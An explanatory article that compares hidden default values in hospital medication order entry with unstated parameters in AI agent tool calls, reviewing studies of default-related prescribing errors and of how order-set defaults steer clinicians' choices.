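# Hidden defaults in agent commands and lessons from clinical order entry errors

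## Defaults in medication orders and in agent commands

A default is a value that a computer system uses when nobody supplies one. A printer makes one copy unless the user asks for more, and a calendar program books a meeting in the local time zone unless the user picks another. Defaults save typing and keep a command from failing or going out incomplete when someone leaves a field blank. Users can usually ignore them, but they matter when a command triggers a consequential action, meaning one that is hard or impossible to reverse, such as giving a drug, paying money or deleting data.

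Hospitals have about three decades of experience with defaults of this kind. Clinicians use computerized order entry (CPOE) software to enter medication, test and treatment orders. The decision support that comes with it typically suggests default doses, routes and frequencies, according to *Computerized Provider Order Entry* (2019), a primer on PSNet, the US government's patient-safety website. These defaults can prevent omissions. In *Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) with Clinical Decision Support Systems (CDSSs)*, Kaushal and Bates (2001) gave an order for amoxicillin with no route of administration as an example of a medication error. Software that fills in the route prevents that error. Kaushal and Bates also warned that an incorrect default dose can lead a physician into an inappropriate order.

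An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by issuing commands to other software. It books a meeting or runs a database query itself rather than explaining how to do it. Like medication orders, these commands have fields. Users rarely specify all of them, so the model or other software fills in the rest. A person may approve the command before it runs, much as a doctor signs an order.

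### A medication order, step by step

US veterans' hospitals are a convenient example because their manuals are public. Suppose a doctor there wants to give an inpatient 500 mg of amoxicillin by mouth every eight hours. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *Computerized Patient Record System (CPRS) User Guide* (2022) sets out the steps.

The doctor types the first letters of the drug's name, picks amoxicillin from a list, and gets a second screen for the rest of the order. In the dosage field the doctor selects or types 500 mg, number and unit together. The route, meaning the way the drug enters the body, may already have an answer: if the hospital has set a default route for the drug, the list offers that route alone, though the doctor can still type a different one. Next comes the schedule, here every eight hours. Clock times for the doses may then appear lower on the screen, if the ward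 or the schedule has them. The doctor also enters the reason for the drug, and the software displays the date and time of the expected first dose when it can work one out. (For a drug that the patient takes only as needed, it cannot.)

Ticking the checkbox for giving an additional dose immediately creates two orders, one for that dose and one for the regular schedule. Current versions of the software also set the priority of each order, even if the doctor has already picked one, and display a message about the change.

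For complex doses, such as a course that starts high and tapers off, the doctor enters the duration on a separate tab. The doctor types a number and either accepts the default unit, days, or changes it. From the second row of the order onward, the software also fills in the route and schedule.

When the doctor accepts the order, the software may warn about an allergy, a drug interaction or a duplicate order, and the doctor decides whether to go ahead. The order goes to the pharmacy only after the doctor signs it.

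Some values in a medication order are still open after the doctor enters it. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *Inpatient Medications Pharmacist's User Manual* (1997, revised 2019) describes how the pharmacist then "finishes" the order. Depending on a setting for the patient's ward, the start time defaults to the closest scheduled dose time, the next one, or the time the order was logged. For the stop date, the software proposes the shortest of several limits, including the hospital's limit for the drug and any duration the doctor entered. If a doctor ordered fourteen days of a drug with a ten-day limit, the software would therefore propose stopping after ten days. Before a 2007 update, the doctor's duration overrode the other limits.

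The pharmacy software also has hard stops, which are checks that block an order until the user changes it or meets a condition. For example, if an order on a regular daily schedule has no administration time, the pharmacist cannot accept it without entering one. The allergy warning on the doctor's screen is weaker, since the doctor can read it and proceed.

The remaining steps involve people again. According to PSNet, the pharmacist checks for interactions and allergies and releases the right quantity of the drug in the right form, and in a hospital a nurse generally gives it to the patient. Both have a chance to notice a wrong value, but what they notice depends on what they know of the doctor's intention, and a default value doesn't show whether the doctor intended it.

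Hospitals also build order sets, which are groups of orders prepared for one situation, often with items already ticked and doses filled in. A set for adults admitted with pneumonia might include a chest X-ray, blood tests, an antibiotic and oxygen. The doctor reviews the list, unticks whatever does not fit the patient, and signs. That one signature can cover dozens of values, most of which a committee chose months earlier for a typical patient.

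### A tool call, step by step

An agent's tool call corresponds to a medication order. It is a structured command containing a tool's name and arguments, which are the values written into the call. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard that divides the work between two programs. The host runs the agent and can ask the user for approval, while the server carries out the tool calls. (The standard's own documents usually call the host the "client" or "application".) MCP's *Understanding MCP servers* lists servers for files, databases, messaging and calendars among the common kinds.

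Before the model can call a tool, the server must supply a tool schema, a machine-readable description of the tool's parameters, their types and which of them are required. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools*, the part of the standard that governs tool calls, describes a weather tool whose schema has one required parameter, the location.

Google runs an MCP server for its calendar, and Google's *MCP Tools Reference* documents the tool that creates events. It requires a title, a start time and an end time. Everything else is optional. Suppose a user asks an agent to put a call with the bank on the calendar for Thursday, from ten to eleven. The model turns the request into a call along these lines:

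```
create_event
  summary:    "Call with the bank"
  startTime:  "2026-12-10T10:00:00"
  endTime:    "2026-12-10T11:00:00"
```

The time zone field is absent, but the model has made no mistake. Google's instructions are to set that field only if the user explicitly states a time zone, because "the server resolves the user's time zone automatically."

Next, the host may prompt the user for approval. The MCP standard recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call, and that hosts show the user the arguments before contacting the server. Neither is required, and the standard prescribes no particular screen. A host can also let users approve certain safe operations in advance. Suppose this host shows a prompt with the three arguments above. They match the request, so the user approves. The server creates the event and returns the result to the host, which passes it to the model.

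For a user at home in London, ten o'clock London time is almost certainly right. But if the user flew to New York the day before and the server still uses London time, the call will appear in the calendar at five in the morning, New York time. This error does little harm, and the user can move the event to the right time. A default could cause the same kind of error if a payment command left out the currency.

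The effective value is the value an action runs with after every default has been applied. Here the effective time zone is London time, which appears nowhere in the tool call. The value source is where an effective value came from: the user, the model, the tool's code, the server, or the environment (the settings of the machine or account on which the command runs). The user supplied the title and both times, and the server supplied the time zone. If the user had said only "Thursday at ten", the model would have been the source of the end time, because the schema requires one. It would probably have made the event an hour long.

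The time zone was one of several values that nobody typed. Google also documents defaults for requests that omit the calendar (the user's primary one), the reminders (the usual ones), the event's visibility (the calendar's usual setting), its type (a regular event), the availability it signals (busy) and the video link (none). For e-mail notifications, the reference gives "ALL" as the default in one place, but in its list of possible settings the unspecified case depends on the action. This hardly matters for a call with the bank that has no guests, but it would matter for an event with forty, because nobody can recall an invitation once people have read it.

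Instead of silently filling the gap, a server can ask the user. The Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) defines a request for doing this through the host. A calendar server that used it would answer the tool call with a request for more input, containing a short message explaining what it needs and a description of a form. The host displays the form, and the user can accept, decline or close it. If the user accepts, the host repeats the original tool call with the answers attached. The form may include defaults, which hosts that support them should fill in beforehand. The host must let the user review and change the answers before sending them. For the call with the bank, the form could have a single field with London already selected.

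### Three degrees of visibility

That form is an example of a visible, editable default. The person making the decision sees it at a point when it is easy to change. The default route on the doctor's screen is another example, although a list with only one entry does little to prompt the doctor to reconsider.

Other defaults are visible but easy to overlook. A doctor who types 2 while thinking of weeks may miss the word "days" beside the duration field. A doctor entering a complex order may miss the route and schedule that the system has filled in on its second row. An agent's host might show every argument of a tool call but put the important one on line thirty or behind a link marked "details". The software may treat these defaults exactly like ones that people notice. Whether someone notices a default depends on the layout, how many other fields compete for attention, and how often the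 person has seen the same screen with nothing wrong on it. Finding out which defaults people overlook therefore requires observing users, not just relying on a designer's opinion of what is obvious.

The approver never sees some defaults, such as the time zone of the calendar event. From here on, a hidden default means one that takes effect without appearing on the screen where a person approves the action. Whether a default is hidden therefore depends on the screen and the person. For example, the stop date of a simple medication order is hidden from the person who signs the order but visible to the pharmacist who finishes it. The steps for entering the order include no field for the stop date. WorldVistA's *Ordering Inpatient Medications (Simple Dose)*, a help page for the same screen, notes only that the hospital's technical staff may have set how many days an order stays active, and advises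 asking them. The pharmacist is shown a proposed stop date.

Documenting a hidden default does not make it visible to the person approving a command. Google publishes its time zone rule, and the model has the rule in the tool's description, but a user who approves three correct arguments does not learn the rule from them. If the value appears only afterwards, in the calendar entry or on the medication chart, the approver can at most repair the damage, which is usually enough for a meeting but may be too late for an injection.

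A signature or a click approves an action as a whole, including its hidden defaults, so it does not show which values the person judged. Nobody can judge a time zone that the screen leaves out, but displaying a value does not ensure that anyone judges it, because people also approve values they have not read. The doctor in the example certainly judged the drug, very probably judged the dose, and may have glanced at the route. It is hard to say whether the doctor considered the clock times, because the signed order looks the same either way. Elicitation has the same problem, even though it puts the question directly to the user. The reply that Model Context Protocol specifies for a completed form consists of the word "accept" and the submitted values, and it does not mark which answers the user typed and which were already in the form when it opened.

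## Medication errors traced to pre-filled values

*Spotlight on Electronic Health Record Errors* (Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority, 2013) examined errors involving defaults in hospital software. The Authority is a state agency that collects hospitals' reports of medical errors and near misses. Its analysts, led by Erin Sparnon, started with 1,249 reports of events between June 2004 and February 2013. According to I Advance Senior Care's *EHR default values could lead to medication errors*, they kept the 487 that contained the word "default" and confirmed that 324 of these involved a default in electronic health record software, which usually includes order entry.

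Most of the errors concerned time. The analysts counted 200 wrong-time errors, 71 wrong-dose errors and 28 errors with automatic stops, which end an order after a set period unless someone renews it. Hospitals pre-fill standard times, such as 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. for every twelve-hourly drug, so that nurses do not have to remember separate times for each patient, as Abramson and Kaushal explain in *Situational (Un)Awareness* (2011). But when a doctor orders an urgent drug just after one of those times, the software may schedule the first dose for the next standard time. The Authority advises hospitals to teach staff the difference between choosing "now", choosing a clock time and accepting the next standard time, according to Relias Media's *Default values in electronic health records pose patient safety and liability risks*. It also advises that the software clearly display the resulting time.

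In 168 reports, the analysts could also tell how the wrong value got into the order. In 128 of these, someone failed to change a default. In 19, the software replaced a value that a user had entered, and in 16, it filled in an entry that someone had left incomplete. Even fewer involved a default that the user could not change. Nine reports described a default that no longer matched clinical practice.

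The figure of 19 may be too low. If software replaces a doctor's entry with the default, the saved order can look the same as one in which the doctor left the default unchanged, and then only someone who remembers typing something else can report the replacement.

Earlier classifications of prescribing errors often mixed an error's result, such as a wrong dose, with its mechanism, such as a default left unchanged. *Understanding prescribing errors for system optimisation* (Raban, Merchant and colleagues, 2024) separates the two, using errors from a children's hospital in Sydney. In the paper's example, a doctor who ordered a fentanyl patch at the wrong dose may have picked the wrong line from a menu or left a default strength in place. Rearranging the menu helps only in the first case. To identify the mechanism, two pharmacists looked at how the doctor had entered each order and then simulated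 the error in a test copy of the software. Their checks included which default the software used when a prescriber selected nothing. The classification has separate entries for default times that nobody changed and for orders that the hospital had configured wrongly. About a quarter of the 526 software-related errors in the study had more than one mechanism.

### How a default becomes an error

A doctor can overlook a wrong default even when the doctor's own notes contain the correct value. *Finding Fault With the Default Alert* (Baysari, 2013) describes a 33-year-old man with epilepsy who was supposed to take 500 mg of phenytoin, an anti-seizure drug, once a day after leaving the hospital. A junior doctor stated this correctly in the discharge note. But the prescribing software set the frequency to three times a day by default, and the doctor, who did not know the software well, didn't notice.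 The prescription therefore came to 1,500 mg a day. The doctor overrode the software's warning about the high dose, and the man's pharmacy filled the prescription without questioning it. Two days later his mother noticed that he was having difficulty walking and contacted his doctors. He recovered, and the hospital changed the default to once a day.

Doctors also accept defaults that they have noticed. Alshahrani, Marriott and Cox (2020), in *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers*, interviewed 23 doctors, nurses and pharmacists who prescribe at one English hospital. They found that prescribers left unsuitable defaults in place partly to reduce conflict with the software. Rishi Agrawal, a Chicago pediatrician whom Relias Media interviewed, blamed order forms that require so much scrolling and clicking that it is very tempting to accept whatever the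 software offers. A more prominent display might have helped the doctor who overlooked the phenytoin frequency, but it would help less when a doctor sees a wrong value and has no time to change it.

In an overwritten entry, someone corrects the pre-filled value, but the software changes it again. Abramson and Kaushal discuss the case of a 75-year-old man with an infection caused by a blocked bile duct. At 8 p.m. on a Tuesday, a doctor ordered an intravenous antibiotic every six hours. The software scheduled the first dose for midnight. The pharmacist was uncomfortable with a four-hour delay and typed 9 p.m. instead. The software turned this into 9 p.m. on Wednesday, 25 hours after the order, and the pharmacist did not notice. By Wednesday morning, two shifts of nurses had looked after the man, and he had received no antibiotic.

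Abramson and Kaushal attribute the change of date to the computer. The midnight default may already have carried Wednesday's date, in which case the pharmacist corrected the default hour but missed that the default date was also wrong.

Editing one field can also reset others. A doctor told Alshahrani and colleagues about a patient who was taking 10 mg of baclofen, a muscle relaxant, once a day. The patient had difficulty swallowing, so staff switched from tablets to a liquid, and the software reset the dose to 5 mg three times a day, raising the daily total to 15 mg. In a safety notice, the software company Cerner (2021) described a related fault in its pharmacy program. If a user skipped or changed the time of the next dose while verifying an order, the program also moved the start of the order to that time, which could delay the first dose.

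Software can also fill in a value that the prescriber does not know. Another doctor in the English study described patients who know they take bisoprolol, a heart drug, but not the dose. The hospital doctors cannot access the records that would show it, so they select bisoprolol and accept the default dose. The resulting order contains a precise dose that nobody chose for this patient, with no sign that the doctor was unsure. An empty field would at least show the next doctor or pharmacist that someone still had to find out the dose.

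An outdated default produces the same error in every order until someone notices it on the order or corrects the setting. In one of the Pennsylvania reports, quoted by Relias Media, a doctor ordered desmopressin, a drug that reduces the water lost in urine, as a nasal spray twice a day. The order had a box, ticked by default, that assigned the drug to the hospital's respiratory therapists, who did not give it. The nurses saw the assignment on the medication chart and assumed that the therapists were giving the drug. The patient missed five doses. The doctor found out only after seeing the patient's sodium level rise and asking a nurse whether the patient was getting the drug. A default like this may be wrong from the start or become wrong when a hospital reassigns the work. The Authority recommended that hospitals periodically review their order sets against current practice.

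Automatic stops keep patients from taking a drug longer than they need it, but they can also interrupt necessary treatment if nobody renews the order. In another Pennsylvania report, someone entered an antibiotic order one evening with a default stop after 48 hours. The ward sent the first dose back to the pharmacy, and the patient received the next two on schedule. Nobody renewed the order, so it dropped off the list of active drugs, and the patient went without antibiotics for two days. On the third day the patient's temperature reached 102.3°F (39.1°C), and a doctor restarted the drug.

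Here the default had no visible effect when the doctor placed the order, but two days later the drug was missing from the list of active drugs. A nurse working from that list would see nothing wrong. A missing drug is harder to notice than a wrong dose, which appears on the chart each time someone gives the drug.

### Numbers mistaken for advice

Doctors can also mistake a number on the screen for a recommendation when it has another purpose. In *Role of computerized physician order entry systems in facilitating medication errors* (2005), Koppel and colleagues studied one widely used ordering system at a teaching hospital between 2002 and 2004. They surveyed 261 junior doctors, held five focus groups and 32 interviews, and watched doctors and nurses at work. They found that the system made 22 types of medication error more likely. In one of these, doctors mistook the pharmacy's inventory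 displays for dosage guidelines. For example, if a pharmacy stocks a drug in 10 mg tablets, the screen may show 10 mg, and a doctor who rarely prescribes the drug may conclude that this is a normal dose, even if most patients need 30 mg.

Such a number can have a similar effect to a default, but it is not one, because the order does not contain it until the doctor enters it. The error is also harder to trace, because the record shows only that the doctor chose 10 mg. Three quarters of the junior doctors reported observing each of the 22 risks, which Koppel and colleagues took to mean that the risks arose weekly or more often. These figures are based on what doctors recalled seeing, not on a count of wrong orders.

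A usual dose can mislead in the same way when the software actually recommends it. For *The impact of computerised physician order entry and clinical decision support* (2018), Pontefract, Coleman and colleagues held four focus groups with 16 pharmacists and 11 doctors at two English hospitals. At the Birmingham hospital, pharmacists can attach a message to a prescription asking a doctor to review it. A doctor there said that "easily 30–40%" of these messages concerned doses that differed from the software's standard dose. This was one doctor's impression, and the study did not check it against the messages. But both pharmacists and doctors recognized the problem and could name the drugs it affected most, such as statins.

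Participants reported that these errors were a particular problem on admissions wards, where doctors record what patients already take at home. The standard dose is a reasonable suggestion for someone starting a drug, but the right entry for someone who has taken it for years is usually their current dose, which may not be available to the software. One of the pharmacists pointed out that the entry then has to be specific to the patient. Pontefract and colleagues accept that default orders can keep prescribing to a required standard, but think they may help less where the regimen varies from patient to patient.

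An unintended default can survive even after a pharmacist questions it. Doctors in Birmingham said they often could not tell whether a colleague had chosen a dose deliberately or just accepted the default, because the notes rarely gave a reason. One doctor would assume the prescription was a mistake and change it. Another, covering a ward at night, described patients who had been taking 10 mg of a blood-pressure drug and now had an order for 5 mg. That doctor tended to leave such orders alone, since there might be a good reason for the change.

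### Mistakes in the configuration

The doctors in these cases could in principle have corrected the value, but some errors are already in the system's settings when a doctor opens the order. *Chemotherapy prescribing errors* (Aita, Belvedere and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 835 outpatient prescriptions from 2007 and 2008 at a hospital in Udine, Italy, where software stored standard chemotherapy protocols and calculated doses from each patient's measurements. The review found errors in 167 prescriptions, or 20%. In 103 of these, the error came from the stored protocol, and many of those prescriptions were otherwise correct. Excluding protocol errors, the rate was 8%.

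Most of the protocol errors were omissions. In 101 prescriptions, doctors did not say how to give the drug, for example by mouth or into a vein. A default route prevents this kind of omission, but the Udine template itself left out the route, so doctors repeated the omission each time they used the protocol. The damage was slight, because pharmacists, nurses or doctors supplied the missing details before anyone gave the drug. Aita and colleagues describe virtually all of these errors as formal rather than substantial.

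The more dangerous errors came from copying. When a doctor told the software to generate a new treatment cycle, it copied the previous prescription without prompting the doctor to confirm the patient's weight, organ function or side effects, so the old dose became the default. Most of the 47 prescriptions with incorrect contents had a copied dose that the doctor should have changed.

Staff intercepted 123 of the 181 errors in the study, and most of these came from the protocols. The other 58 reached patients, including doses that nobody had recalculated. None did serious harm, though Aita and colleagues acknowledge that a few could have. A missing route is easier to catch because a pharmacist can see it just by reading the prescription, whereas last month's dose looks plausible until someone compares it with this month's blood tests. The hospital corrected its protocols and began work on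 a version of the software that blocks critical functions until the doctor fills in the missing data.

### Frequency and harm

The Udine researchers reviewed every prescription in their sample, including the correct ones, so they could calculate an error rate. The Pennsylvania analysts had only reports of errors. They could not calculate a rate from the 324 reports without knowing how many orders with defaults the state's hospitals handled over those nine years. The count also includes only errors that someone noticed and reported.

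The search for the word "default" probably missed some cases. A nurse who finds a dose scheduled for the wrong time may not know that the software chose the time, and so would have no reason to use the word. Errors from hidden defaults are therefore especially likely to be missing from the 324 cases.

Hospitals classified 314 of the 324 recorded events (97%) as errors without harm and six as unsafe conditions. The remaining four involved temporary harm. The interrupted antibiotic and the missed desmopressin each led to a hospital admission or a longer stay. The other two patients needed treatment or another intervention. One had received too high a default dose of a muscle relaxant. The other had received an extra dose of morphine because someone had accepted a default time too soon after the previous dose.

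Another search of the same database suggests that four is an undercount. Rider, Gaunt and Grissinger (2016), in *Prescribing Errors that Cause Harm*, looked for prescribing errors that injured patients between July 2004 and June 2016, whatever words the reports used, and found 811. In 116 of these a patient missed doses of a needed drug, and in 15 of the 116 the prescriber had failed to reorder a drug after an automatic stop. One patient was on long-term antibiotics for an infected wound after heart surgery. By policy, the pharmacy ended antibiotics after ten days unless the order specified otherwise. The drug stopped without the doctor's knowledge, the patient missed three doses a day for ten days, and the infection returned to the bloodstream.

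The two counts are not exactly comparable. The later search covered three more years, and Rider and colleagues did not know which hospitals used electronic ordering, so some of the 15 stops may have come from rules that pharmacists applied by hand. Still, automatic stops alone accounted for more harm in the second search than all defaults combined did in the first.

Studies that review patients' charts give a better idea of frequency. Baysari and her colleagues examined two commercial prescribing systems and counted how often doctors failed to change an incorrect default time. They found 17 errors of this kind per 100 admissions with one system and 3 per 100 with the other. The gap suggests that the software or its settings matter a great deal, though differences between the hospitals may explain part of it. These figures do not give the chance that a particular default will be wrong, because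 one patient may have dozens of orders.

More recent work shows that software-related prescribing errors persist even as staff gain experience with the system. Raban, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal study of the manifestations and mechanisms of technology-related prescribing errors*, followed an Australian children's hospital after it introduced electronic ordering in 2016. Pharmacists reviewed 35,322 orders and found 1,315 errors with the potential for at least moderate harm. The software's design or operation had probably contributed to 428 of them, about a third. The rate of these software-related errors fell from 1.49 per 100 orders at the start to 0.87 after one year, then rose to 1.11 after four years, which was not significantly different from the starting rate. These figures cover every kind of software-related error, including menu mistakes and duplicate orders,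 so they don't show what share defaults caused.

The same limitation applies to *Implementing a New Electronic Health Record System in a University Hospital*, a study of error reports in Helsinki from 2018 to 2021. It linked 92 severe medication errors, 43% of the severe total, to the hospital's new record system. Timing, which was the main problem in the Pennsylvania reports, was still a concern at the end of the 2010s. ECRI's *Medication Errors from Dose Timing Discrepancies in EHRs* (2019) listed differences between the dose time a prescriber intends and the time the software schedules among the top ten health technology hazards for 2020.

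Studies of errors also leave out the errors that defaults prevent. Agrawal made this point about the Pennsylvania analysis, which does not record how often the same systems prompted a doctor for the right value or corrected a mistaken one. A prevented error rarely produces a report. If a default supplies the correct route for a thousand orders and the wrong one for two, a reporting system may receive reports of the two errors but will receive none about the thousand correct orders. Finding out whether a default does more good than harm requires comparing what clinicians order with and without it.

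## How order-set defaults steer what clinicians order

In 2012 the Hershey Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Pennsylvania, changed one checkbox in each of two order sets. Doctors used these sets to order transfusions of red blood cells and of platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot. Each set offered a blood test to measure the effect of the transfusion. At first, doctors had to tick a box to order the test. Then the hospital pre-ticked the box, so the test was ordered unless they unticked it.

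Olson, Hollenbeak and colleagues (2015) counted the orders under each setting in *Default settings of computerized physician order entry system order sets drive ordering habits*. When the box was empty by default, doctors ordered the test with 266 of 3,197 red cell transfusions (8%). When it was ticked by default, they ordered it with 2,521 of 4,381 (58%). For platelets, the rate rose from 7% to 59%. After about three months, the hospital cleared the platelet box again, and the rate fell back to 7.5%. Medical advice about the tests had not changed in the meantime.

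The hospital reversed the platelet default because clinicians objected. The extra tests meant drawing more blood through central lines (tubes that run into a large vein), and the clinicians feared this would cause more infections, especially among cancer patients. Nobody had considered this risk when pre-ticking the test.

Olson and colleagues concluded that doctors follow order sets with little thought about what the patient needs. This seems a little harsh, since doctors unticked the red cell test in over 40% of transfusions. If patients were similar under both default settings, about 8% of orders would have included the test under either setting, about 42% would have left it out, and the default would have determined the other half. The effect on patients may have been smaller, because the count included only tests that doctors ordered within five minutes of the transfusion and would have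 missed a test ordered separately the next morning.

### Adding and removing drugs

*Using 'nudge' principles for order set design* (Bourdeaux and colleagues, 2013) examined one addition to an order set and one removal in an English intensive care unit. Doctors admitting a patient could start from a template of common drugs and fluids and remove whatever the patient should not have. In January 2010 the unit added chlorhexidine to the template, an antiseptic mouthwash meant to prevent pneumonia in patients on ventilators. The unit's care standards already called for the mouthwash, but before the change doctors had prescribed it for only 327 of 591 ventilated patients (55%). Afterward they prescribed it for 1,483 of 1,640 (90%).

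Hydroxyethyl starch, a fluid that supports the circulation, was suspected of harming patients. Senior doctors had already given talks about the danger. Use fell after a study reported harm in January 2008, then rose again. In April 2009 the unit removed the fluid from the template, so anyone who wanted it had to search for it. The share of patients receiving it dropped from 54% of 2,177 patients before the change to 3% of 4,022 after it, and the average volume per patient fell from 630 ml to 20 ml.

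The unit had no comparison group and was running other campaigns to improve care at the same time. The starch result also involves more than a default, because someone still had to decide to give the fluid when it was on the template. Removing it from the template took away a convenient option as well as a pre-filled order.

Changes that leave every box unticked have less predictable effects. *The Impact of Changes to an Electronic Admission Order Set on Prescribing* (2020) compared 100 intensive care admissions before and 100 after a hospital revised its order set. Doctors ordered a newly listed type of stomach-protecting drug for 20% of patients, but nobody ordered a new option for giving acetaminophen on a regular schedule instead of as needed. The hospital also moved lactated Ringer's, a fluid it wanted doctors to use more, to the top of the list, but orders for it fell from 17% of patients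 to 4%. The move didn't work as intended, though it may not have caused the drop, because the patients admitted after the change needed less fluid overall.

### Trials of default quantities

The best evidence on defaults in prescriptions comes from opioid painkillers, because American hospitals have tried hard to reduce unused tablets. *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults* (Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomized trial covering 490 prescribers and 21,331 patients at 32 primary care clinics and four emergency departments in New York. At half of the sites, the software began to fill in 10 tablets on new prescriptions for common short-acting opioids. The other sites kept their old settings, typically 30 tablets or a blank field. Prescribers could change the number at any site.

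At the sites with the new default, the share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer rose from 38% to 54%. It also rose at the other sites, from 28% to 36%, probably because doctors were becoming more cautious with opioids anyway. After adjusting for differences between the sites and patients, Bachhuber and colleagues estimated that the default raised the share by 7.6 percentage points and reduced prescriptions by about two tablets on average. Looking only at the sites with the new default would have suggested an increase of 16 points, about twice the adjusted estimate.

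The same problem could affect the results from Hershey and the English unit. A background trend probably doesn't explain the platelet test results, though, because the rate jumped by 50 points and then fell back when the hospital cleared the box.

Overall, patients at the sites with the lower default did not need significantly more repeat prescriptions or emergency visits. In an exploratory analysis, however, both rose among patients on the more tightly controlled opioids relative to patients on the other opioids. Ten tablets may have been too few for some patients on the more tightly controlled drugs.

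In another randomized study, Juan Carlos Montoy and colleagues varied the default number of opioid tablets in two large urban emergency departments. George (2020) reported in *Opioid Rx Drop When Default EMR Settings Change* that lower defaults led to smaller prescriptions. According to HCPLive, prescriptions were only 2.9 tablets smaller with a default of 5 than with a default of 20, and 1.8 tablets smaller than with a default of either 10 or 15. If some prescribers had accepted any default while the rest ignored it, the difference from the 5-tablet default should have been twice as large at 15 as at 10. Prescribers seem to have been more willing to change a default the further it was from what they considered reasonable.

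Two other emergency departments introduced a default of 10 tablets where doctors had previously typed the quantity. Delgado, Shofer and colleagues (2018) found in *Association between electronic medical record implementation of default opioid prescription quantities* that prescriptions for exactly 10 tablets rose from 20.6% to 43.3% of the total. Those for 11 to 19 tablets fell from 33.5% to 20.1%, and those for 20 fell from 22.8% to 16.1%. Most of the increase therefore came from prescriptions that would otherwise have been somewhat larger.

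*Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* describes six software tools meant to bring treatment of older adults with diabetes closer to guidelines. One put recommended drugs at the top of a list, and others displayed advice. Adherence to the guideline improved by about five percentage points in a pilot at two clinics, but the full randomized trial found no effect. Doctors still had to act on these suggestions, whereas a pre-filled value takes effect if they do nothing.

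### Defaults outside hospitals

Psychologists and economists have studied defaults in many other settings, such as pensions and organ donation. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets with 73,675 participants. Each dataset compared people who got an option unless they opted out with people who had to opt in to get it. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83. For yes-or-no choices, the share of people who ended up with the option was 27 percentage points higher when it was the default.

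The results varied so much that this average is a poor forecast for any particular default. In 46 of the datasets the default had a clear positive effect, in ten it had no statistically significant effect, and in two it backfired. The average could also be too high if researchers tend to publish striking results and leave disappointing ones unpublished. Jachimowicz and colleagues found no signs of this, and their correction for missing studies raised the average to 0.80. They warned, however, that such tests are unreliable when results vary this much.

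Researchers later disagreed about the average effect of nudges in general, which are changes in how choices are presented that leave people free to choose. A meta-analysis of 447 effects put the average at 0.43 standard deviations, according to Data Colada, a blog about research methods. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed the data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* and got 0.04. Another team's correction also gave an average of about zero, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026).

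Defaults may still have an effect. The data included many other techniques, and critics objected that averaging such different things means little. Maier and colleagues themselves accepted, in a passage that PsyPost quotes, that the variation "implies that some nudges might be effective." But the dispute is a good reason to distrust the figure of 27 points. The New York trial is a better guide for order entry. Bachhuber and colleagues published their plan in advance, which makes an unwelcome result harder to hide, and found an effect less than a third as large. Hospitals that change a default and see no difference probably write fewer papers about it, so the Hershey result may be near the top of the range.

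### Effort, advice and inattention

People may keep a default because changing it takes effort, because they take it as a recommendation, or because they never notice it. Jachimowicz and colleagues also consider that people may see the default as the status quo, so changing it feels like giving something up. They found larger default effects in studies where the default seemed to convey a recommendation or the status quo. Those studies differed in other ways too, so this comparison alone can't establish why people keep defaults.

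An organ donation experiment described in *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) gives a reason to doubt that effort alone explains why people stick with defaults. When participants had to choose for themselves, 79% agreed to donate. When donation was the default, 82% did, and when not donating was the default, only 42% did. Switching away from either default presumably took about the same effort. But the default against donation apparently prevented almost half of the people who would otherwise have agreed from doing so, while the default for donation changed the answer of only about one in seven of those who would otherwise have refused. The people who refused may have felt more strongly about it, or not donating may have seemed normal.

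At Hershey, effort and inattention fit the evidence better than the idea that doctors took the pre-ticked test as advice. If they had, they should have kept ordering it at least sometimes after the hospital unticked the box, but the ordering rate returned almost exactly to its old level.

For opioids, by contrast, a default may shape prescribing habits that persist after it is removed. *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults* (Lord, Walker and colleagues, 2026) uses data from 2017 and 2018 to examine a Memphis emergency department that removed a default of 20 tablets. The average prescription fell from 18.2 tablets to 15.4. Emergency staff and senior surgeons prescribed clearly fewer tablets, but surgical trainees and the surgeons' nurse practitioners and physician assistants prescribed about as many as before.

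Lord and colleagues suspect that these prescribers had come to see 20 as the normal quantity, since senior surgeons treating similar patients did cut back. Their explanation is plausible but unproven. The hospital had no comparison group, and two earlier studies of removing opioid defaults found little change. Lord and colleagues suggest that the 15-tablet defaults in those studies were closer to what prescribers would have chosen anyway.

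The New York trial also suggests that prescribers notice the default quantity. Before the trial, the software typically proposed 30 tablets or left the field blank, but the median prescription was for 15, so most prescribers must have been entering their own number. The quantity of opioids matters more to doctors than a routine blood test does, so they probably give it more attention.

Some doctors overlook a wrong value and others see it but don't change it, as the phenytoin case and the interviews with English prescribers showed. Researchers can't distinguish the two by counting orders alone.

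### Errors that defaults prevent

Because defaults are easy to accept, they can also spread good practice quickly. For example, doctors had failed to prescribe the mouthwash for 45% of ventilated patients, even though their own unit required it, and the template cut that share to 10%.

A similar change reduced inequality between patients at the University of Pennsylvania's health system. In *Change in Default Prescription Length and Statin Prescribing Behavior*, Mehta, Fanaroff and colleagues (2025) studied a new 90-day default for statins, which patients usually take for years. Longer prescriptions mean fewer trips to the pharmacy and fewer chances to run out. The share of prescriptions written for 90 days rose from 71% to 92%, an increase of 20 percentage points relative to a thyroid drug whose default had not changed. The gap between Hispanic and white patients in receiving the longer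 prescription fell from 20 percentage points to 7. The gaps for Black patients, patients from poorer neighborhoods and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, disappeared. Doctors could still override the default, and about 8% of prescriptions were for 30 days.

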